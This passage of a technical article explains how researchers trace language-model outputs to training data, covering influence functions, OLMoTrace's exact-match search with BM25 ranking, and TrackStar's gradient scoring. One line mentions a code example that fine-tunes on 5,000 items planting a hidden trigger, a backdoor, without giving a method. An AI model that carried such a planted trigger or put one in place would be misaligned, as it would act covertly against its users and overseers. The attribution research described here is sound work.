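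A list of the top ten or twenty sequences is therefore a sample of the training text that shaped an answer, and usually accounts for little of the total influence. This limit applies to any tracing method that returns a short list, with or without a word filter.

### Abstraction grows with model size

The small and large models differed on other queries in the study much as they had on the shutdown query. One query asked for false information about the prime minister of Canada, and the completion said that he was Justin Bieber and that he had made the rock band Nickelback the country's official government band. In the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 50 sequences contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top 50 were political satire, fake news articles and parodies. For a school problem about a girl selling hair clips, the small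 model's top sequences included a lawsuit about the clips on a lift cable, while the large model's included worked calculations.

The trend is clearest across languages. The researchers took the top ten English sequences for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recalculated the same sequences' influence. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. A TF-IDF search with the Korean query would have little chance of finding the English sequences, because they share almost no tokens with it.

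The filter therefore misses more influential text as models grow, and even the largest model in this study is small by current standards. The problem is smaller for plain facts. For queries such as "Inflation is often measured using", followed by "the Consumer Price Index", the top 100 sequences often contained the needed information in models of every size. A query about David's birthplace is also of this kind.

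Most of the evidence on abstraction comes from people reading examples, and the researchers were somewhat selective about which examples they showed. They usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, though they did not know whether these were errors. Some of the published examples rank second, third or fourth by influence. As a partial check, the researchers had paid annotators read the top sequences for seven queries, and the annotators judged most of these sequences relevant.

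The study also found that influence was, on average, spread about equally across all layers of the network. The sequences with the most influence through the lower and upper layers tended to share words with the query, while those with the most influence through the middle layers tended to share its themes. When the researchers counted only the middle layers for the inflation query, the top sequence discussed several economic indicators but never mentioned the Consumer Price Index. Because TF-IDF scores shared words, it matches influence through the lower and upper layers more closely than influence through the middle layers.

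### Reversed phrases

The researchers noticed that the top sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the man. To test whether the order mattered, they invented a fact (the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff) and wrote training sequences that stated it in different ways. They calculated each sequence's influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

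Rewording made little difference as long as the name came last. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", reduced the influence sharply. The score stayed the same when the researchers deleted the presidency from the reversed sentence and left only the name, so the remaining influence didn't depend on the fact. Order had a similar effect in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one sequence in which each English sentence was followed by its Mandarin translation scored 0.116. With each pair in the opposite order, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

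TF-IDF gives both orders the same score, so about half of the sentences it retrieves for a fact could have almost no estimated influence. The second stage, which uses influence functions, can correct this.

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation. A model starts representing the words it has already read in its lower layers, but uses its upper layers to predict the next word. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent the name and how the upper layers predict the office. The reversed query instead depends on how the lower layers represent the office and how the upper layers predict the name. The researchers caution that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so over a full training run, a model might still learn to connect the two orders in ways this method can't detect.

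### Storing gradients and filtering by meaning

Later researchers have tried to avoid the word filter without repeating the scan for each batch of queries. Lin, Long and colleagues (2024) presented an early such system, RapidIn, in *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models*. It compresses each training gradient by a factor of more than 200,000 and stores the result, which makes loading a gradient much faster than computing it. RapidIn compares a new query's gradient with every stored one, so it excludes no sequence for lack of shared words. The comparison finishes within minutes, over 6,000 times faster by their measurement.

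The demonstration was much smaller than pretraining. The example in huawei-lin's *RapidIn* code uses 52,000 fine-tuning items plus 5,000 that plant a hidden trigger in the model. Its stored gradients need about 8 gigabytes of disk space. Chang and colleagues later stored compressed gradients for all of C4, a pretraining corpus.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also filters the training sequences first, but by semantic similarity instead of TF-IDF. A separate model turns the query and each training sequence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then keeps the sequences whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The Marat sentence would be much more likely to pass this filter than the TF-IDF one.

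Bao and colleagues also address a question that Grosse and colleagues left open: how to trace a fine-tuned model's output to its pretraining text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, so a change in the pretraining corpus would also change the fine-tuned parameters and the output. Their multi-stage influence function estimates this effect through both stages of training, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature.

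An embedding filter is still biased, but towards sequences that the embedding model treats as similar. Li, Le and colleagues found that retrieval by similarity can favour examples that look relevant over ones that raise the target's probability more. Their test used similarity for the final ranking, whereas a filter only has to get the right sequences into a large pool. The finding is still a reason to doubt that similar meaning is a safe substitute for influence.

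### Removing the influential text and retraining

None of these systems directly shows what a word filter would miss. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a better test using grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, few enough that they could calculate every sentence's influence without a filter. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ by a word or two. In one pair, patients "didn't investigate themselves" or "didn't investigate itself".

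For each phenomenon, the researchers ranked every sentence in the corpus by its influence on the model's preference for the grammatical sentences. They used hand-written rules to remove the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction itself, and called the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences the indirect evidence. Then they deleted the indirect evidence and retrained the model from the same starting parameters, with the data in the same order. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

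Deleting the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than the random deletion did for all 15 phenomena in all five models. On test pairs not used in the ranking, the additional drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The drop was also specific to the phenomenon whose evidence was deleted, with a median of 11.4 points for that phenomenon and 0.3 for the others.

Among sentences without direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also deleted the 60,000 that best matched the vocabulary of the test pairs by BM25. This did less harm than deleting the influential ones. The influential sentences' BM25 scores were only 1.15 to 1.33 times those of the random sentences, and about half those of the BM25 group, so a strict word filter would probably have discarded most of them. But they did share structure with the test pairs. In the 11 phenomena where structure could be compared,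 the influential sentences met the structural conditions for the construction at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. One influential sentence for the pair about the patients was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a subject and a matching reflexive but lacks the relative clause that makes the test sentence hard.

Sindlinger and colleagues scored training sentences by subtracting the score for the wrong sentence of a pair from the score for the right one. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself", all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the construction, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. This seems to favour word search, but many of the influence methods' other top sentences were related to the construction, as "the boy hurt his knee" is.

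A sentence can contain a construction without the model needing that sentence to learn it. For five phenomena, none involving reflexives, Dai and colleagues had enough direct evidence to delete 60,000 sentences of it, and this hurt accuracy less than deleting the indirect evidence. But they deleted only part of the direct evidence, so the rest may have been enough to teach the constructions.

Some of the largest losses were in phenomena the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31% before the deletion, below the 50% expected from guessing. In these cases, the deletion may have changed how the models handle the test's stock phrases more than it changed their grammar. Grammar is also especially hard for word search, because "patients" and "couch" have nothing to do with the rule the sentence tests, whereas the rare words in a query about Jacques-Louis David name its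 subject.

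## Exact matches ranked by BM25 across trillions of tokens: OLMoTrace

Unlike TF-IDF, OLMoTrace accounts for word order. It first looks for exact word sequences, then uses BM25 only to rank the documents that contain them. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced the tool in April 2025 as part of the Ai2 Playground, a website where people can chat with Ai2's open models.

After a model replies, the user can press a button to highlight parts of the reply that occur word for word in the training data. A panel lists documents that contain them, each with a snippet of 80 tokens around the match, which the user can extend to 500. Clicking on a highlight narrows the list to its own documents. To produce this display, the program

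1. finds the longest stretches of the reply, called spans, that occur word for word in the training data;
2. keeps the spans with the rarest combinations of tokens, one for every 20 tokens of the reply;
3. fetches up to ten documents for each span;
4. merges overlapping spans, and snippets that come from the same document;
5. ranks the documents by BM25 and colours both documents and highlights by relevance.

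### The models and corpora it covers

At launch the tool covered three models. For the largest, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues indexed 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. That is about 900 times as much text as Grosse and colleagues scanned in a typical unfiltered search. Of these tokens, 4,575 billion came from pretraining. Another 34 billion came from mid-training, a shorter stage that follows pretraining, and 1.6 billion came from post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram, the search engine behind the tool, lists indexes of almost the same size for the other two models, OLMo 2 13B and OLMoE.

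In November 2025, Ai2 released the Olmo 3 models, whose pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, and connected them to OLMoTrace. In December, it added two updated models, Olmo 3.1 Think and Olmo 3.1 Instruct, to the Playground, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement. But as of June 2026, infini-gram's public list had no index for any Olmo 3 corpus. Outside researchers can therefore run their own searches on the OLMo 2 training data, while for Olmo 3 they must use the Playground or build an index themselves. The training datasets they would need are public, as the European Open Source AI Index (2026) records for Olmo 3.1 Think. In November 2026, Ai2 announced its newest language models, the five small ones in the Olmicro suite, with checkpoints, code and training logs, but did not mention OLMoTrace.

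### Finding the longest matches with a suffix array

Checking every span of a reply against trillions of tokens would be hopeless without an index. Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which one sentence is enough to illustrate. Let the whole training corpus be "David was born in Paris and died in Brussels", with its words numbered from 1 to 9. A suffix is everything from one word to the end of the text, so this corpus has nine suffixes. The suffix array lists their starting positions in alphabetical order:

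| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and died in Brussels |
| 2 | 3 | born in Paris and died in Brussels |
| 3 | 9 | Brussels |
| 4 | 1 | David was born in Paris and died in Brussels |
| 5 | 7 | died in Brussels |
| 6 | 8 | in Brussels |
| 7 | 4 | in Paris and died in Brussels |
| 8 | 5 | Paris and died in Brussels |
| 9 | 2 | was born in Paris and died in Brussels |

The index stores only the numbers in the middle column, along with the text. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase in neighbouring rows. "In", for example, occupies rows 6 and 7, so it occurs twice, at words 8 and 4. To find these rows, a program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle row, discards the other half of the list, and repeats. Doubling the corpus adds only one step to this search.

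Now suppose a model writes "David was born in Paris in 1748". The corpus doesn't contain this sentence, but looking it up still finds the longest match. The sentence belongs alphabetically between rows 4 and 5, and one of these two neighbours must share at least as many opening words with it as any other suffix in the corpus. Row 4 shares five words and row 5 shares none, so the longest match starting at "David" is "David was born in Paris".

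The program repeats the lookup from each later word. It finds "was born in Paris", "born in Paris" and so on, and discards them because they lie inside the first match. From the second "in" it finds only "in", which is outside the first match, so the program keeps it for now. "1748" has no match.

The real index contains tokens instead of whole words, and the tool trims each match so that it doesn't begin or end partway through a word. A match also can't continue past a full stop or a line break, so if a model copied a whole paragraph, the tool would find a separate match for each sentence.

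Liu and colleagues sped up the search mainly by finding the longest match from each position with a single lookup. A reply of 458 tokens has about 105,000 possible spans, but the program needs at most 458 lookups and can run them in parallel. Each lookup takes about 40 binary-search steps in each of the index's 12 parts, and each step reads the disk twice, once for the suffix array and once for the text. That makes about 960 reads per starting token. The disks can do 80,000 reads a second, so they can finish the reads for a 100-token reply in 1.2 seconds.

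In a test on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use, with replies averaging 458 tokens, OLMoTrace took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the spans and fetch the documents. The disk calculation predicts 5.5 seconds for a reply of that length. The program may be faster than predicted because it skips tokens that continue a word. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, the dissertation of the tool's lead developer, Liu (2025), shows this step in pseudocode. The suffix array that makes this speed possible needs a lot of storage. Together with the text, it takes up about seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for the OLMo 2 corpus.

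### Rarity in the choice of spans

Most matches in a reply are uninteresting, because any fluent English text contains phrases that occur in the training data. The second step therefore ranks spans by what Liu and colleagues call span unigram probability. The program looks up each token's share of all tokens in the training data, multiplies the shares for a span together, and keeps the spans with the smallest products. This favors spans with rare tokens and also long spans, because every extra token makes the product smaller.

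Here are two spans of five words, with invented frequencies and each word treated as one token:

| Span | Frequency of each word | Product |
|---|---|---|
| at the end of the | 0.004, 0.05, 0.0003, 0.025, 0.05 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| painted the death of Marat | 0.00002, 0.05, 0.0001, 0.025, 0.0000001 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The product for the span about Marat is 300 million times smaller, so the program would keep that span well before the common phrase. The negative logarithm of each product is a sum with one weight per word, much like a sum of IDFs. This sum is 23.3 for the common phrase and 42.8 for the span about Marat. A phrase of similarly common words would need to be about nine words long to reach the same sum as the five words about Marat.

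Multiplying the frequencies assumes that words occur independently, the same assumption that causes problems for names in TF-IDF. The filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" would score as extremely rare, although it appears on a vast number of web pages. Frequencies for pairs or triples of tokens would help, but Liu and colleagues decided against them because they are hard to compute in advance.

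The program keeps one span for every 20 tokens, rounded up, so it keeps 23 for a 458-token reply. The spans it kept in the 98 conversations had a mean length of 10.4 tokens. At that length, 23 spans can cover only about half of the reply, even if none overlap.

Looking for the longest matches also hides shorter ones. Suppose a reply says that David was born in Paris on August 30, 1748. If one page contains that whole sentence and 500 others contain only the part up to "Paris", the program fetches only the one page. So the number of documents in the panel is a poor measure of how much support the token "Paris" has in the corpus.

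### Rarity in the ranking of documents

Most of the longest matches occur no more than ten times, so the program can fetch every document that contains them. When a span occurs more often, the program picks ten occurrences at random. BM25 then ranks only the fetched documents, so it can't recover a better document that the random choice left out.

The BM25 query combines the user's prompt and the model's reply. IDF is calculated over only the few hundred documents that the program fetched, so it depends on how rare a word is among them, not in the whole corpus. Suppose 150 out of 200 fetched documents contain "Louis" and four contain "guillotine". The simple formula log(N/n) gives "Louis" a weight of 0.29 and "guillotine" a weight of 3.91. In the invented million-document corpus used earlier, "Louis" had a weight of 4.61.

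This makes sense for a second ranking, because a word found in most of the documents can't help choose among them. If the spans had mostly matched stock phrases on unrelated pages, few of the fetched documents would contain "Louis", and its weight would be high enough to rank the ones about David higher.

A long reply can produce higher BM25 scores than a short one because it has more words to match. Liu found that the highest possible score was roughly 0.18 times the number of characters in the reply, and divided every score by that maximum. A normalized score of 0.7 or more counts as high relevance, 0.5 to 0.7 as medium, and below 0.5 as low. For a 2,000-character reply, the maximum would be about 360, so a document would need a raw score of 252 to rate as high and 180 to rate as medium.

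Each highlight has the relevance level of its most relevant document, with stronger colours for higher levels. In the 98 conversations, 14% of documents and 19% of spans reached the high level. Liu chose the thresholds because they seemed to match what people expected.

These levels describe a document's overlap with the whole conversation. Someone tracing the single token "Paris" can click on its highlight to remove documents for other spans. But the BM25 score of each remaining document still depends on hundreds of other words, so a page can rate as highly relevant because it discusses David's paintings at length.

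### How relevant the top documents are

Liu and colleagues tested the ranking by giving each of the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations a score from 0 to 3. Their example is a question about breast cancer symptoms. A document about brain cancer symptoms would get 0, one about cancer in general 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one about a symptom specific to breast cancer 3.

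One human expert scored the results of an early version. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. The researchers then gave the task to a language model, GPT-4o, choosing the model and its instructions to agree with the expert as well as possible. Its scores were a little lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, and had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. They used GPT-4o to judge a series of changes, each added to the ones before:

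| Version | Average score, top five | First document scores 2 or 3 | Top five that score 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1.28 | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| Stop dropping spans that occur more than ten times | 1.37 | 57.1% | 49.4% |
| Choose spans by token frequency instead of length | 1.44 | 64.3% | 52.9% |
| Let BM25 read 500 tokens around the match, not 100 | 1.49 | 62.2% | 54.5% |
| Add the user's prompt to the BM25 query | 1.50 | 63.3% | 55.1% |

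Switching from length to token frequency raised the share of first documents that were relevant by seven percentage points, the largest gain in that column. This is direct evidence that rarity helps, though the test was so small that the gain amounts to seven conversations. Adding the prompt made almost no difference, perhaps because a reply usually repeats the important words of the question.

In the final version, the first document scored 1.82 on average. No person scored that version, and the researchers tuned it on the same conversations they used to report its score, so it might score lower on new conversations. Even by these scores, almost half of the top five documents were too general or on a different topic.

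The scale measures topic, so a document can get the top score even if it contradicts the reply. The invented page that says David was born in Lyon would deserve a 3 because it matches a question about his birthplace in both topic and scope.

### A calculation traced to post-training data

One of the paper's examples comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. In the problem, a player picks four numbers from one to ten, and a lottery then draws four. Given that at least two of the player's numbers come up, how likely is it that all four do? The OLMo model solved it correctly. OLMoTrace highlighted one line of the solution,

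10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

and found the same line, in the same typesetting code, in the post-training data.

The line counts the ways to draw four numbers from ten. This is a standard calculation, and the match makes it plausible that the model had learned the whole line rather than working it out afresh. But the answer doesn't depend on the total of 210 possible draws, which cancels out. Of those draws, 90 match exactly two of the player's numbers, 24 match three and one matches all four, so the probability is 1 in 115. The harder part is seeing that one should divide by these 115 draws, and a match for the line about 210 gives no information about how the model learned to do that.

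The example also shows why searching every stage of training is useful. Liu found that 96.7% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining, 0.9% from mid-training and 2.4% from post-training. Post-training supplies only about 0.035% of the tokens, so its share of the results is about 70 times its share of the text. This is unsurprising because post-training data contains many assistant-style replies. Liu told VentureBeat that Ai2 had used the tool to discover that some of OLMo 2's post-training data "was not good".

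### What highlights and gaps mean

A highlight means that the same words occur in the same order somewhere in the training data. The document containing them may disagree with the reply or be about a different subject. In the paper's fact-checking example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool finds the same words in ten documents. The user still has to check the claim, but the tool makes this quicker by showing the surrounding text and, for most pretraining documents, linking to the original web page. Liu and colleagues recommend reading both, because words can mislead out of context and some websites are unreliable.

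Merged highlights are easy to misread. Suppose a long reply includes the false sentence "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of Lyon". Pages about the painter might contain "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" followed by "Paris", while a page about someone else contains "was born in the city of Lyon". If the program keeps both spans, it merges them because they overlap, and the user sees one unbroken highlight over a sentence that no document contains. The user could discover this by opening the documents.

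Stock phrases can also fill the panel when the model invents facts. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Willison (2025) asked Olmo 3-Think to write a conference biography of him. The model's reasoning included the false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched one of the phrases it highlighted, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", to a page about another man. None of the documents it showed was related to Willison. Choosing the rarest spans doesn't help here, because OLMoTrace can choose only among spans that have a match.

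Text without a highlight may still have plenty of support in the training text. It may have an exact match that the tool dropped in the second step, since highlights can cover only about half of a typical reply. It may also have support in different words. For example, the sentence about the French capital and the painter of the dying Marat states David's birthplace, but the tool wouldn't find that sentence for a reply that says he was born in Paris.

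Small changes in wording can hide a source from OLMoTrace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) changed the names of variables and other identifiers in code snippets, then checked how high OLMoTrace and another system, HST, ranked the true source. OLMoTrace did better than HST on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than HST, on a scale where 100 means the true source always comes first. Each new name breaks an exact match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. HST compares sets of small fingerprints taken from the code, so it can still recognise a source when some of them have changed.

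The same limit affects what researchers can conclude from a lack of matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the public OLMo 2 index to trace the model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text in those answers matched the training data word for word, and the matches were mostly in the reasoning, not in the final decisions. The paper takes this as evidence that the model isn't just repeating memorised moral decisions. It is evidence against word-for-word copying, but the model could have learned a decision from passages that express it differently. A decision may also be only a few words long, too short to produce a long match.

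### Matches and causes

Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a match "as having a causal effect" on the model's output, or to treat the documents as supporting evidence or citations for it. They justify searching by shared words with the rule of thumb that training text resembling an output is likely to have influenced it. They tested the tool's speed and the relevance of its documents, but not this assumption.

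Ai2's publicity has been less careful. A newsletter from Ai2 (2025) describes the tool as tracing outputs "back to their source", and the Olmo 3 announcement, as Willison quotes it, promises that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". An exact match can't show why a model gave an answer. When a fact appears on a thousand pages, the ten shown in the panel are a random sample, and the model would very probably have given the same answer without them. Ai2 was more cautious at launch. The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace* reported then that the institute didn't intend the documents as the definitive source of what a model had learned.

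A long and unusual match is still better evidence than a high BM25 score alone. Two writers are unlikely to produce the same 30 uncommon words by chance, so a model that produces them probably learned them from one of the matching documents or from another copy. A match on a phrase like "was born in the city of Paris" is very weak evidence, because a model could easily put those words together without having read that exact phrase.

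One way to go beyond matching is to estimate how much the documents found by a word search influenced the model. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) does this to study why models from the OLMo and Llama families express more or less confidence in their answers. It retrieves ten training examples in each category by their shared words, then uses gradients to estimate each one's influence. Like the filter of Grosse and colleagues, this word search can miss relevant examples that use different words, as the paper acknowledges.

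## Word overlap against gradient influence in tracing facts: TrackStar

Comparing word search with gradient methods requires knowing where a model learned a fact, and pretraining corpora don't include that information. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues built a benchmark that does, called FTRACE-TREX. They took sentences from Wikipedia summaries, blanked out a name in each, and fine-tuned mT5, an existing language model, to fill in the blanks. They then kept the questions that the model had failed before fine-tuning and answered correctly afterwards. The sentences that state the answer to such a question count as its sources.

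Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A method gets 1 for a question if it ranks a source first, 1/2 if its highest-ranked source is second, and 1/10 if it is tenth. MRR is the average over all questions. BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn, a gradient method that multiplies the question's gradient by the training sentence's gradient at several stages of training, scored 0.62 at best. Comparing the model's internal representations scored 0.64. These two methods had an advantage over BM25 because they ranked only a few hundred sentences per question, always including the sources, to save computation.

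TracIn did better with gradients taken before fine-tuning (0.62) than during it (0.49), although the model learned these facts during fine-tuning. TracIn's scores may have reflected how similar the texts were more than what the model learned from them.

The benchmark also suited BM25. mT5 was pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have already partly learned many of the facts and gained little from the sentences, leaving a gradient method little to detect. The questions also used the same names as the sentences. Akyürek and colleagues therefore made another set of facts about invented entities, each with several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", so that a question and its source often used different names. On this set, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. BM25's lead on the first benchmark thus depended on shared names, though real text about real people usually has them.

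Two years later, Chang and colleagues made the comparison on a full pretraining corpus. They pretrained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, which has 160 billion tokens. Their gradient method, TrackStar, scored all 365 million passages for every query, without a word filter first.

### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar turns the query and each passage into a list of 65,536 numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

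score(z, q) = cosine(G(z), G(q))

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

Here z is a passage and q is the query. The calculation starts from the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which covers every token of a passage but only the answer in the query. In the running example, the query's gradient therefore gives the parameter changes that would make "Paris" more likely after "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of". The calculation then applies four corrections.

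The **optimiser correction (V)** keeps parameters that have large gradients on any text from dominating the comparison. V holds each parameter's typical squared gradient, and dividing each gradient by the square root of this value puts them all on a similar scale. The optimiser used the same averages to scale its steps in pretraining, so the corrected gradient is also closer to the change that training on the passage would make.

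**Random projection (P).** P reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which makes it small enough to store. Each number is a random mixture of the original values, and the projection roughly preserves how well two gradients line up. The optimiser correction has to be applied before the projection, while each parameter still has its own value.

**Curvature (R).** R estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC for the same purpose. TrackStar applies the inverse square root of R to both the passage gradient and the query gradient, so multiplying the two applies the full inverse. But Chang and colleagues found that computing R from the training passages alone led to retrieving too many passages that matched only the form of the question. All the birthplace queries contain "was born in the city of", and their gradients share large components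 that have nothing to do with David. The researchers therefore computed a second R from the queries and mixed it with the first, which weakens roughly the 1,000 strongest components that the queries share.

TrackStar scales each gradient to length 1 because long passages tend to have large gradients, which can make them rank high for every query. Suppose the query's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), a short passage has the same gradient, and a long passage has (10, 0). Without scaling, the dot products are 1 for the short passage and 6 for the long one, so the long passage ranks first. With scaling, the scores are 1 and 0.6, and the short passage ranks first. A TrackStar score therefore measures how closely the directions of the two gradients match, and no longer estimates how much a passage would change the answer's probability.

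Scaling the gradients to unit length made the most difference. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, it raised the MRR from 0.064 for the plain gradient product to 0.266. Adding the optimiser correction raised it to 0.300. Adding an ordinary R as well did not help (0.295), but using the mixed R instead raised the MRR to 0.365.

### Stating a fact and raising its probability

The researchers traced the correct answer for each of 5,415 facts, ranging from rare to very common, even when the model would have answered incorrectly. The largest model got 1,592 of the facts wrong.

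One test checks whether the retrieved passages state the fact. It uses MRR and recall at ten, which here means the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages. The Wikipedia sentences came with labels, but C4 has none, so another language model judged whether any three consecutive sentences of a passage supported the fact. A manual check of its judgments found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives.

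In the other test, which the researchers call tail-patching, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, using the pretraining settings, and measured the change in the answer's probability. If p(Paris | context) went from 0.600 to 0.609, the passage would score 0.9 percentage points. They repeated this for each of the top ten passages, starting from the same finished model each time, and averaged the results over all queries.

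They compared TrackStar with BM25, with simpler gradient scores, and with Gecko, a Google model that turns texts into embeddings and finds those closest in meaning:

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Recall at ten, Wikipedia | Rise in points, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Recall at ten, C4 | Rise in points, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
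| Gradient product | 0.064 | 11.4% | 0.35 | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Unit-length gradients | 0.300 | 41.3% | 0.71 | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

(The plain gradient product included the optimiser correction on C4 but not on Wikipedia.)

BM25 and Gecko were far better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. In C4, BM25 ranked such a passage in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much as BM25's.

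Off-subject passages do not fully explain why BM25's retrievals moved the model less than TrackStar's. Training on Wikipedia sentences labeled as stating the fact raised its probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's passages. TrackStar also stayed ahead of BM25 when the researchers changed the test. With prompts reworded as "The birthplace of [name] is", the rise was 0.79 points for TrackStar and 0.22 for BM25. When the researchers counted only the top passage for each fact, the rises were 1.90 and 0.81.

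BM25's lead in C4, where a language model did the judging, is better evidence than the Wikipedia results. The model was trained on C4, so the Wikipedia results show what those sentences would teach it if it were trained on them. The Wikipedia labels also favour word matching, because the researchers sometimes counted a sentence as stating a fact when it merely contained both names.

The size of the collection also affects the scores. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues included about 300 wrong sentences among the candidates for each fact, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. The small candidate sets used in 2022 had made gradient methods look much better than they were.

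### Influential passages that do not contain the fact

For Jacques-Louis David, TrackStar's top passage gives his birthplace, so the two notions of support agree. They disagree for the prompt "Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in the city of", with the answer "Paris". The top passage mentions neither Forest nor Paris. It is about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* into 569 animated GIFs.

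Other top passages suggest several ways in which a text can help without stating the fact:

| Query and answer | Influential passage | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa | A comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title | A first name that goes with a place |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema had the native language: Dutch | A family history that says he was born in Amsterdam | A step of inference |
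| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw" | The same relation between other names |
| Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit | An episode of a comedy podcast about comics | None visible |

For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts, as would be expected if the model had learned nothing about someone like Alemayehu Shumye and based its answer on the Ethiopian first name. Across all the queries, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer.

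This points to a weakness of tail-patching as a test of where a fact came from. Training on a passage can raise p(Paris | context) by teaching the model something about David, or by teaching it that "Paris" is a likely answer after a French name. Tail-patching measures the effect on only one prompt and one answer, so it can't distinguish the two. A passage that also made the model answer "Paris" for Rembrandt would still get a high score. It would influence the token, but nobody would cite it as the source of the fact.

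Guesses of this kind account for some correct answers. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and others, who found that models can recall facts even when the researchers could not find a fact's two names together in the training text. Christoph and colleagues attributed this to the models favouring certain answers and to transfer from related facts.

Saturation has the same effect. The slope of a token's loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. At p = 0.6 the size is 0.4, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. Once a model has learned a passage about David well, the word "Paris" in it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and less predictable words mostly determine the gradient's direction. A passage that taught the fact early in training can therefore look unimportant at the end. Chang and colleagues suspect this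 happened with the most common facts, for which TrackStar found fewer passages that state the fact.

TrackStar probably ranks some passages as influential by mistake. For a query about the language of "Présent", which is French, the model answered "English". One of the top passages for that answer was a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" over and over. TrackStar adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, so many weak connections can outweigh one good one. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proposes to fix this by scoring each token of a document separately and combining only the highest scores.

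TrackStar also found a passage stating the model's answer for 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, often because the answer was actually right. For example, Ricky Gervais is both an actor and a comedian, but the model's answer of "actor" was marked wrong because the answer key has "comedian".

### Larger models and longer training

TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training text. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on passages that state a fact and less on loose associations. However, even for the largest model, the sentences that state the fact raised the fact's probability less than the passages TrackStar retrieved.

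Their conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond what they measured. A better model may also represent names and cities more distinctly, which would make its gradients more useful for search regardless of which text it learned the fact from. The trend also comes from three related models, the largest of which is small by today's standards. In a study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

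The trend can be reconciled with Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. Their clearest examples were refusals, satire and word problems, not plain facts. A larger model can draw on themes when it writes satire and still depend on particular statements when it names a birthplace.

### One training step is not retraining

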